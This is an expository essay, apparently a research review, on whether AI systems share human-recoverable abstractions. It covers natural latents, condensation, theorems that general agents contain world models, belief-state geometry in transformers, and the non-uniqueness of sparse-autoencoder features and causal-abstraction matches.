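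The example illustrates Theorem 1 well, but neither of its latents is natural. The median omits too much information. Knowing that heads was more common doesn't tell us whether the coin lands heads 55% of the time or 95%, so given the median, the two batches' head counts still share about three bits of information. The bias contains too much information, because it is continuous and no finite batch of flips can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias improves redundancy but makes mediation worse. Wentworth and Lorell present the bias of a die and the temperature of a gas as approximate natural latents, but only as intuitive examples, without calculating the errors. Calculating them would be useful because the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

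The errors also depend on how one groups the data into observables. If each of a die's 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, the proven bound is poor, because it gets worse as the number of observables grows. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another gives a much better bound.

### What Alice and Bob must already share

Neither theorem assumes anything about what Bob is made of, so he could be a transformer, a brain or a machine that nobody has designed yet. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latents in the old theory are functions of the latents in the new one. A scientist could therefore check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory without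 knowing what the next theory will be. The argument about future agents needs this kind of result, and the result depends on three assumptions about Bob.

One condition is that Bob makes the same predictions as Alice about the two observables, though they may disagree about other things. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that they are less tolerant of differences in prediction. Suppose Bob gives Alice's model one chance in 2⁵⁰ of being right and puts the rest of his probability on a model with a different structure. Fifty bits of evidence could bring him round to her view, which is very little compared with the information in a large system. Until he gets that evidence, his predictions may have no natural latent that matches hers. This may be how concepts should behave, since a short experiment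 can settle a dispute between two theories of how the brain works, and the winning theory may need its own vocabulary. But it means that an agent's greater knowledge could stop the theorem from applying to it.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into observables in the same way. The theorem does not require the observables to be separate in space or time, but Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them that way.

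Lastly, Bob's latent must mediate. An agent that predicts each observation directly from all the earlier ones may have no separate mediating variable. Current language models are trained to predict text in roughly this way, so experiments are needed to determine whether their activations contain a mediator for a given pair of observables. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* also assumes, in a footnote, that the two agents' latents are related only through the data, though it suggests ways around this assumption.

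Even when all these conditions hold, translation is guaranteed in only one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, her natural latents are functions of his latents. His latents may contain much more, and there is no guarantee that he could express the rest in her terms. That guarantee would require his latents to be natural too, and hers to mediate.

The theorem also does not show that Bob will keep Alice's concept as a separate item. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that he will. Limited bandwidth between a system's input and its predictions favours passing along the smallest mediator, and unreliable inputs favour relying on what the system can recover from any of them. Both tendencies seem plausible, but neither is a theorem, and the argument for convergence needs something like them.

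### The Telephone Theorem and its critics

Wentworth's earlier mathematics of abstraction was about information at a distance. Its main result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game where players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a chain of variables *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on, each of which depends on the past only through the one before it. The mutual information between *X*₁ and *X*ₙ never rises as *n* grows, and it can't go below zero, so it levels off. From then on, each step passes along essentially all the remaining information about *X*₁.

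Wentworth concluded that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only quantities which are exactly equal from one part of the system to another can carry the conserved information. This was attractive because finding such quantities means solving equations, which is much easier than the brute-force integration he wanted to avoid.

Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the first full proof of the theorem in *Natural Abstractions*, but argued that it establishes less than Wentworth had claimed. It describes only what happens at infinite distance, while the abstractions people care about apply at intermediate distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

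Wentworth had written that the abstractability claim was now "basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that abstractability is a claim about small summaries, and that the theorem doesn't address their size. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. His experience of physics had led him to assume that there would be few conserved quantities.

Wentworth also hoped to show that once the abstraction is known, the remaining details follow an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient formulas that includes the bell curve. To do this, he extended an old statistical result, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The extension holds, but his proof of the link to abstractions was wrong, and he told the critics he thought the whole claim had an 80% chance of being false.

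A more basic objection is that which abstractions exist depends on the variables chosen to describe the system, before any mathematics is done. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, because either position reveals which side both particles are on. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two numbers need not share any information.

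Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred choice, because interactions are local. An agent's senses do not normally mix the states of five distant patches of space, and changing the internal description of each patch does not change what the patches share. One of the critics was not convinced, because centres of mass are reasonable to track and they combine particles that may be far apart. Wentworth's reply seems adequate for agents that perceive the world through eyes and hands, but less clearly adequate for one that receives already aggregated data from thousands of sources.

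Natural latents answer some of these objections. They apply to as few as two variables, without a chain or infinite distance, and every condition has an explicit error. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, describes handling approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The choice of variables is now a stated assumption, which is clearer but doesn't solve the problem. The theorems still don't show that natural latents are common in the world or small.

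They also leave the objection about encoding unanswered. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to perform and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. If Bob's latent is a scrambled version of Alice's, the two contain exactly the same information. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, so the theorem is satisfied, but no one could carry out the translation in practice. Wentworth accepted this objection too and said that encoding had become his main focus.

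The theorem guarantees that a translating function exists, but the function might be too complicated to use or take too long to compute. The theorem also takes Bob's latent as given, whereas an interpretability researcher has a network's weights and activations and doesn't know which part mediates. The researcher could treat all the activations together as the latent, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the human concept is somewhere in the network, which is little help in finding it. Of the six premises, natural latents support convergence under stated conditions but provide almost no support for recovery.

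### Condensation

A natural latent over two observables is also a single undivided variable, even though it might combine several concepts, such as the temperature of a gear and its speed. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that the earlier mathematics similarly defined everything that parts of a system share as a single object, without separating it into distinct concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts.

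Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains condensation using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the answers are in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any question asked. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. For instance, a notebook on differential equations should be separate from the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics, and carry the labels of both.

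This differs from compression, which Ruthenis's proposal relies on. In his example, two measurements, *X* and *Y*, contain 10 bits each and have 6 bits in common. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Asked about *X* | Asked about *Y* | Asked about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate 10-bit notebooks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One compressed 14-bit notebook | 14 | 14 | 14 |
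| A shared 6-bit notebook and two 4-bit notebooks | 10 | 10 | 14 |

If the only goal is compression, the single notebook is enough, even though it may be an unreadable jumble. Only the last arrangement is as good as possible for every set of questions, and it isolates what the measurements have in common.

In the formal theory, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents, with at most one latent for each subset of the observables. The score for a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any of them, counting only the information each latent adds to the broader latents above it. This score is always at least the joint entropy of the set. If the two are equal for every set, the system is a perfect condensation.

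*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the conditions under which this is possible. Every latent must be a function of each single observable to which it contributes, which is the redundancy condition again. The latents must also form a hierarchy, with broader latents above narrower ones, and satisfy certain independence relations. The paper's example is 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a latent for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group and one for the shape that all the clusters share. This condensation isn't perfect, because the centre of a cluster can be estimated only roughly from a single point.

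Eisenstat proves that when two condensations of the same observables are perfect, any latent in one, bundled with all the latents above it, determines and is determined by the corresponding bundle in the other. When the condensations are only approximate, some of the information in a concept may be in neighbouring ones, so recovering it may require a slightly larger bundle. Gillen and Chiang also prove that any natural latent gives a condensation, with the natural latent at the top and one latent for each observable below it, though the error doubles. The agreement between two natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

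Condensation has several of the same limits. Good condensations do not always exist, even approximately. For example, suppose two bits are set by independent fair coin flips, and a third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Any two of the bits are independent, so no pair has anything in common to put in a shared notebook, but any two determine the third. Three separate notebooks therefore use 3 bits to store 2 bits of information.

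The theory also doesn't limit how hard the clerk has to think, so a notebook could be written in a code that takes centuries to decipher. Demski finds the rules of the information desk artificial. The results require visitors to ask several questions at once and the clerk to fetch everything with a matching label, and he sees little justification for these rules apart from the theorems they make possible. He still thinks condensation might be applied to a network's activations to produce more readable features.

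Later work suggests that agreement between condensations may often be looser than a one-to-one match between concepts. According to *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a one-to-one match requires the latents in each system to be well separated, meaning that no two contribute to nearly the same observables. In the essay's example of a system that meets its conditions, each observation is the sum of rolls of several biased dice, and the latents are the biases. The essay calls for less artificial examples.

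Many real scenes lack this separation. A tree's overall shape and the shape of one large branch affect many of the same points in an image. The essay also considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down at random at each step. One agent might summarise the path by its position at the halfway point, then at the halfway point of each half, and so on. A second agent might use its positions at different points. The two sets of positions don't match one for one, but a few of the second agent's are usually enough to estimate any one of the first's confidently. If two AI systems were related in this way, a researcher who had identified a concept in one would have to look for it in the other as a combination of several concepts.

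## Must every capable agent contain a model of the world that can be read out?

Natural latents let two agents translate a concept if the second agent has a latent that accounts for how the observables are related. The mathematics doesn't explain why an agent would have one. A selection theorem is meant to provide this kind of explanation by deriving what a system must contain from its success at some range of tasks. It assumes only that the system performs well, so its conclusion holds for any architecture.

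Such a result can prove very little. Conant and Ashby titled their 1970 paper on the "good regulator theorem" *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes much less. A regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in a fixed way, and the theorem counts any fixed set of responses as a model, even if the response is the same in every situation.

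Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it, whatever its training or architecture. For example, an agent that only works in one house can treat the temperature and the thermometer reading as two things that go together. If it also has to cope when someone holds a match to the thermometer, it needs to have learned which of the two depends on the other.

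The 2025 paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals.

### Questioning an agent about its world

Richens, Abel and their colleagues represent the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the current state exactly, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a good approximation to all these probabilities.

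A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then immediately turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% must succeed at least 72% of the time.

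Suppose a robot in a corridor faces a door that sticks, so a push gets it into the laboratory only 30% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot can offer it a choice between two goals. It can first raise its left arm and then get through on at most *k* of its next ten pushes, or first raise its right arm and then get through on more than *k*. It returns to the corridor after each push. Every push counts, so the robot can't change the odds after raising an arm. To do well, it has to pick the likelier goal at the start, and the arm it raises reveals its choice.

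| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left arm |

A perfect agent switches arms at *k* = 3, and 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30%. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the average. The researcher can get a finer estimate by asking about more pushes. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

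An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because choosing a far less likely goal would exceed its failure rate. If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A question about 100 pushes has depth 201, with one step for the arm and two for each push. With a failure rate of 10%, the bound for the sticking door is √(0.42 / (200 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.048, so the estimate must lie between about 25% and 35%. This bound is conservative, since calculating the odds directly shows that an agent this reliable would have to switch at exactly 30.

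Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With a failure rate of 90%, the same guarantee takes 900 pushes instead of 100. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with a true probability of one in a thousand, the bound for 100 pushes and a 10% failure rate allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability. A capable agent may therefore know very little about rare events, including some that matter a great deal for safety.

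Short-sighted agents need not contain a model of the world that can be read out. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to bring about results in the next step, even its perfect behaviour can't be used to narrow down the probabilities of different outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to work. If every action in the corridor had the same effect, any choice would be perfect, whether the door opened 1% of the time or 99%.

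They also tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, applying it to agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With a maximum goal depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the agents with the least experience and 0.032 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the procedure appears to be more robust than the proof guarantees. However, these agents were planners with an explicit world model built in, so the experiment is evidence only that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. The claim that an agent built without a model would acquire one rests on the proof.

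### What the theorem leaves open

The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work on any system that meets the conditions, whatever its architecture. That includes transformers, recurrent networks and systems whose developers keep the weights secret. Unlike a probe (a small model fitted to read some property from a network's activations), it doesn't need refitting when the network changes.

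The result does not show where the model is inside the agent, or whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues reason that the activations must encode the model because they determine the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. This is true only in a loose sense, because the estimate for one door combines the answers to many questions that the network processes separately. The network could answer all of them correctly without ever representing the figure of 30%.

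An extreme case is a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. A researcher could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the table, so it contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think this kind of usage is unhelpful. They would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts positions perfectly by looking up sequences of moves. On their definition, a network has learned a world model only if a simple function, usually a linear one, maps its activations to a meaningful summary of the world, and no equally simple function could do the same from the raw input. A realistic agent would have too many possible goals for a table, so it would need something more compact. This makes an internal model plausible, but the theorem doesn't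 prove that there is one.

The researcher also has to supply the states. By asking about the door, the researcher has already divided the building into a corridor and a laboratory, and can't learn from the answers whether the robot divides it differently. The procedure is therefore not an abstraction-discovery algorithm.

Estimating every transition probability would also be impractical for a detailed description of the world. Twenty states and five actions give a manageable 2,000 probabilities, but a panel of thirty on-off switches has about a billion possible states, and so more than a billion billion pairs of states for every action. A researcher with good abstractions could ask about a few summary states instead, if those states predict one another well enough to meet the theorem's conditions, but would need another way to find those abstractions.

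### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that never choose at random and that see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. If the agent may choose at random, its failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise, it could answer every question by tossing a coin, which would give it at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.048 to about 0.074 for the sticking door with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 10%.

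The result for partly hidden worlds is strange, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. It has unlimited time, so it can get back to the door by wandering at random and only has to choose correctly at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for slowness.

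*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by using bets about observations. After seeing some history, the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a 75% chance of following one history and a 25% chance of following another, but the agent's memory is in the same state after both, so it must bet the same way both times. If it always bets on the event, it does as well as possible after the first history. After the second, it wins 25% of the time when it could have won 75%, a loss of two-thirds. Its average loss is one-third, and betting at random doesn't reduce this. So if an agent's average loss is low, few pairs of histories like these can leave its memory in the same state.

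This tells us something about the agent's internals, since its memory must be in different states after the two histories. Nayebi also proves that if two agents make every distinction that the bets strongly reward, and no others, their memory states match one to one. The proof applies to any architecture, but real networks probably don't meet its condition, because they make many other distinctions. The mapping between the two memories may also be complicated, which leaves the same gap as the theorems about natural latents.

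The distinctions an agent must make also depend on which bets it faces. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its tasks never test.

### The geometry of belief

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction first developed for chaotic systems, to predict what the information inside a network looks like.

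The paper introduces the idea with a machine that has three hidden states. In state A it emits a 0 and moves to B, in B it emits a 1 and moves to C, and in C it emits a random bit and moves back to A. Its output therefore repeats the pattern 0, 1, random. An observer who knows the rules but arrives at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of one-third.

Suppose the observer then sees a 1. B always emits a 1 and C does so half the time, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from B. The machine then moves from B to C, or from C to A, so the observer now gives C a probability of two-thirds and A one-third. Suppose the next symbol is a 0. C emits a 0 half the time and A always does, so the 0 is equally likely to have come from either (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1). The machine then moves from C to A, or from A to B, so it is now in A or B with equal probability.

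If the observer had seen 0 and then 1, the machine would have to be in C. After either "0, 1" or "1, 0", the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. But the symbol after next is certain to be a 0 after "0, 1", while after "1, 0" it is a 1 three times out of four. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even though they lead to the same prediction about the next symbol.

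In general, let η be the list of the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and let *T*⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of chances that the machine emits symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state. Seeing *x* changes η to

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The hidden process alone determines which points an ideal observer visits.

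For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a different three-state process, Mess3. An ideal observer's beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal in the triangle. The researchers trained a transformer to predict its output, then used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional final residual stream where the activations matched those beliefs. In the best plane, the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

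The controls make it unlikely that the regression produced a convincing picture by accident, as it might have with 64 dimensions available. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which lead to the same prediction about the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between these beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information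 about the more distant future, although its training directly rewarded only predicting the next symbol.

This time the geometry was missing from the final layer, and Shai and colleagues found it only when they combined the activations from all the layers. This fits their theory, because a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol just before it produces its output. A tool built after the Mess3 experiment to read beliefs from the final layer would therefore have failed on another transformer only because the training data were different.

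The derivation of the geometry doesn't depend on attention or any other part of a transformer, so any architecture that predicts the same data equally well, including further ahead, should need to make the same distinctions. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a linear map can read them out. That is an experimental finding about transformers, and another architecture might encode the same beliefs in a form that no linear map can recover. A recurrent network may be at least as likely to keep them in one place, because its running memory is its only record of earlier inputs.

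The technique also requires knowing the hidden process in advance, because the regression needs the correct belief for every input. Nobody can calculate these beliefs for the process that produces English text.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a sequence model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately had also learned Newtonian mechanics, which explains those paths by gravity. Their inductive bias probe examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of information. If the model had learned Newton's laws, its extrapolations should have favoured the true forces on the planets.

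Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind the model's force predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula it found made no physical sense. More data alone doesn't seem to fix this. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, reports that no representation of forces emerged even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

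The assumptions of the selection theorems explain much of their apparent conflict with this result. The theorem about general agents doesn't apply, because a model that only predicts orbits takes no actions and pursues no goals. Even if the theorem did apply, it might not require the model to learn about forces. In that theorem, a world model is a record of which states follow which. For a single planet orbiting a star, Kepler's ellipses predict the next position as well as Newton's laws do, so a network that had learned only the ellipses would have an excellent world model in this sense.

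The result is also compatible with the belief-state experiments. To predict an orbit, a network must track the planet's position and the size, shape and timing of its ellipse. For one planet and one star, these determine the planet's acceleration at every point, and so the force on each kilogram of it, but the network never has to calculate that force. Shai and colleagues looked for quantities that an ideal predictor must track, whereas Vafa and colleagues looked for a quantity that physicists use to explain the motion, which a predictor may not need.

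Nayebi's point about untested distinctions suggests adding tasks where the ellipses fail. For example, if a star suddenly lost half its mass, a network that continued its planet's old ellipse would be wrong about where the planet goes. Richens and Everitt's theorem also concerns changes of this kind. But passing such tests would still not require a representation of force, since physicists can derive the same motion from energy without mentioning forces.

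The theorems' assumptions do not explain why the model's force predictions followed a nonsensical law when a simple one was available. *From Kepler to Newton*, which centres on this question, describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores on inductive bias probes perform better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on the same world model. This gives developers a reason to favour such models, and a more general agent would face more tasks on which shortcuts like the ellipses fail. Future agents may therefore share more knowledge of how the world works than today's narrow predictors do, though each could still represent that knowledge in its own concepts.

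## Do abstraction-finding algorithms return one answer?

If an abstraction-discovery algorithm gives different results when researchers run it twice on the same network, then different results on a transformer and a state-space model don't show that the two networks hold different abstractions. The premise that researchers can recover abstractions from inside a system therefore depends on identifiability, which means that only one internal description fits the available evidence, apart from harmless relabelling such as listing the same features in another order.

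An early example is Wentworth's unstable search for a naive Bayes model in the equations for chemotaxis (bacterial movement). *The Plan − 2023 Version* reports that the conditions for a match were linear equations, which are usually easy to solve.

A pair of linear equations shows how the answer can still be unstable. If *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* + 1.001*y* = 10.002, then *x* is 8 and *y* is 2. If 10.002 is changed to 10.005, both are 5. The two equations impose almost the same condition, so a tiny error in the data can change the answer substantially.

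Wentworth concluded that his definition left out constraints that people unconsciously use when they see something as an agent. One candidate is that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to things in its environment. He tested a toy version of the idea on a single system, so his result is weak evidence about abstraction-finding in general. But later experiments found similar problems in methods that researchers use on neural networks.

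### The same network with a different random seed

A number called the seed determines a sparse autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

Paulo and Belrose compared two of the resulting dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other in the way that maximises the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by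 decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this rule, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

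Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would probably not have learned that the network represented those citations.

The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders trained with the penalty λ‖*z*‖₁ overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input. Earlier studies of smaller, penalty-trained dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

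A shared random seed can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Google used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features had one in either almost all of the others or almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because this study used a different model and number of features, and matched features by their decoder vectors alone.

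Removing a set of stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to concern spelling and punctuation more than meaning.

The individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same subspace. The disagreement is a problem for someone who expects each feature to be a concept, but not for someone who only wants to know which region of activation space matters.

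Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from the ones most likely to reappear. The new dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well. That makes the answer more repeatable but not necessarily correct, because every run relies on the same assumptions about how networks store features.

### 45,000 explanations of one small network

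*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough that its possible explanations could be listed. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". An explanation had to specify the gates and their locations in the network.

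Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly without the rest. They found 85. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for matching groups of neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

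The simplicity of the task may partly explain this result, since XOR has only four combinations of inputs and so provides little evidence for choosing between explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A general-purpose system has to use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, which may narrow the choice further. But the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

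Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for a network researchers can keep testing, but it's less reassuring for claims about future systems, because two explanations that fit today's network equally well may lead to different expectations about the next one.

### Causal abstraction

Méloux and colleagues used a test from the theory of causal abstraction to match algorithms to the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks.

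For example, a network might take two pairs of colours and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm for this has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, and outputs "yes" if the variables are equal. An interchange intervention replaces the value of one variable in the calculation for one input, called the base, with its value from a second input, called the source.

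| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: red, red, blue, green | yes | no | no |
| Source: red, blue, green, green | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the first variable taken from the source | no | no | yes |

The researcher then does the same to the network, copying the activations that supposedly hold the first variable from the source run into the base run. If the network's answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts, that is evidence that those activations hold the variable. The test is demanding because neither input would produce a "yes" by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

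Usually no single neuron holds the variable, so the researcher has to learn an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The researcher applies φ to both sets of activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation, which amounts to assuming the network stores the variable along certain directions.

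### When every algorithm fits every network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be put in a list (as texts can), that every layer retains all the information about the input, that any layer can be set to produce any possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though some can fail.

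The reason is roughly that φ can act as a lookup table. If each input produces different activations, φ can identify the input, compute whether the first pair of colours matches, and store the answer in the coordinate that the researcher will swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can look up activations that make the network give the required answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though φ is doing the computation.

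Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using neural networks as φ. On a task like the one with the colours, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights. They also tested Pythia models on predicting the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. With complex maps, an algorithm for this task matched untrained models of every size tested almost perfectly. The problem therefore also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover, since the untrained models couldn't do the task.

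One check did expose the false matches, because accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in φ's training data. Testing on new kinds of input therefore helps, but it requires knowing which differences between inputs to try.

This result makes it harder to design an algorithm that works on every architecture. Methods that look for directions may miss concepts that a new design stores in some other way, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks sometimes do this already. A more flexible φ would remove the assumption about directions, but a method flexible enough to fit every architecture may find the same algorithm in networks that use it and networks that don't. An untrained network is a useful control, because if the method finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that the trained network uses it.

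### Restricting the maps

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store the relevant variables as directions. Linear maps gave more sensible results in the 2025 experiments. For the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, their accuracy roughly tracked the model's progress at the task and neared 100% only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured the linear assumption but acknowledged that they couldn't justify the intuition formally.

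More recent work shows that linear maps can produce false matches too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a map can join two unrelated directions in a network. If φ is linear, swapping one coordinate changes the base activations *h*_b to

*h*_b + *v* (*w* · (*h*_s − *h*_b)),

where *h*_s is the source activations, *w* is the direction the map reads from and *v* is the direction it writes to. For φ to be invertible, *w* · *v* must equal 1, but the two can otherwise point in quite different directions. Suppose *w* mostly picks up whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and *v* controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the coordinate will then make it look as if the model chooses between "is" and "are" according to the subject's gender. No competent model of English does this, yet the researchers found a map in Pythia 1B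 that made it appear to.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which makes false matches harder to produce. But a direction halfway between one suited to reading and one suited to writing can partly do both, and the paper proves that rotations can also produce false matches under stricter conditions.

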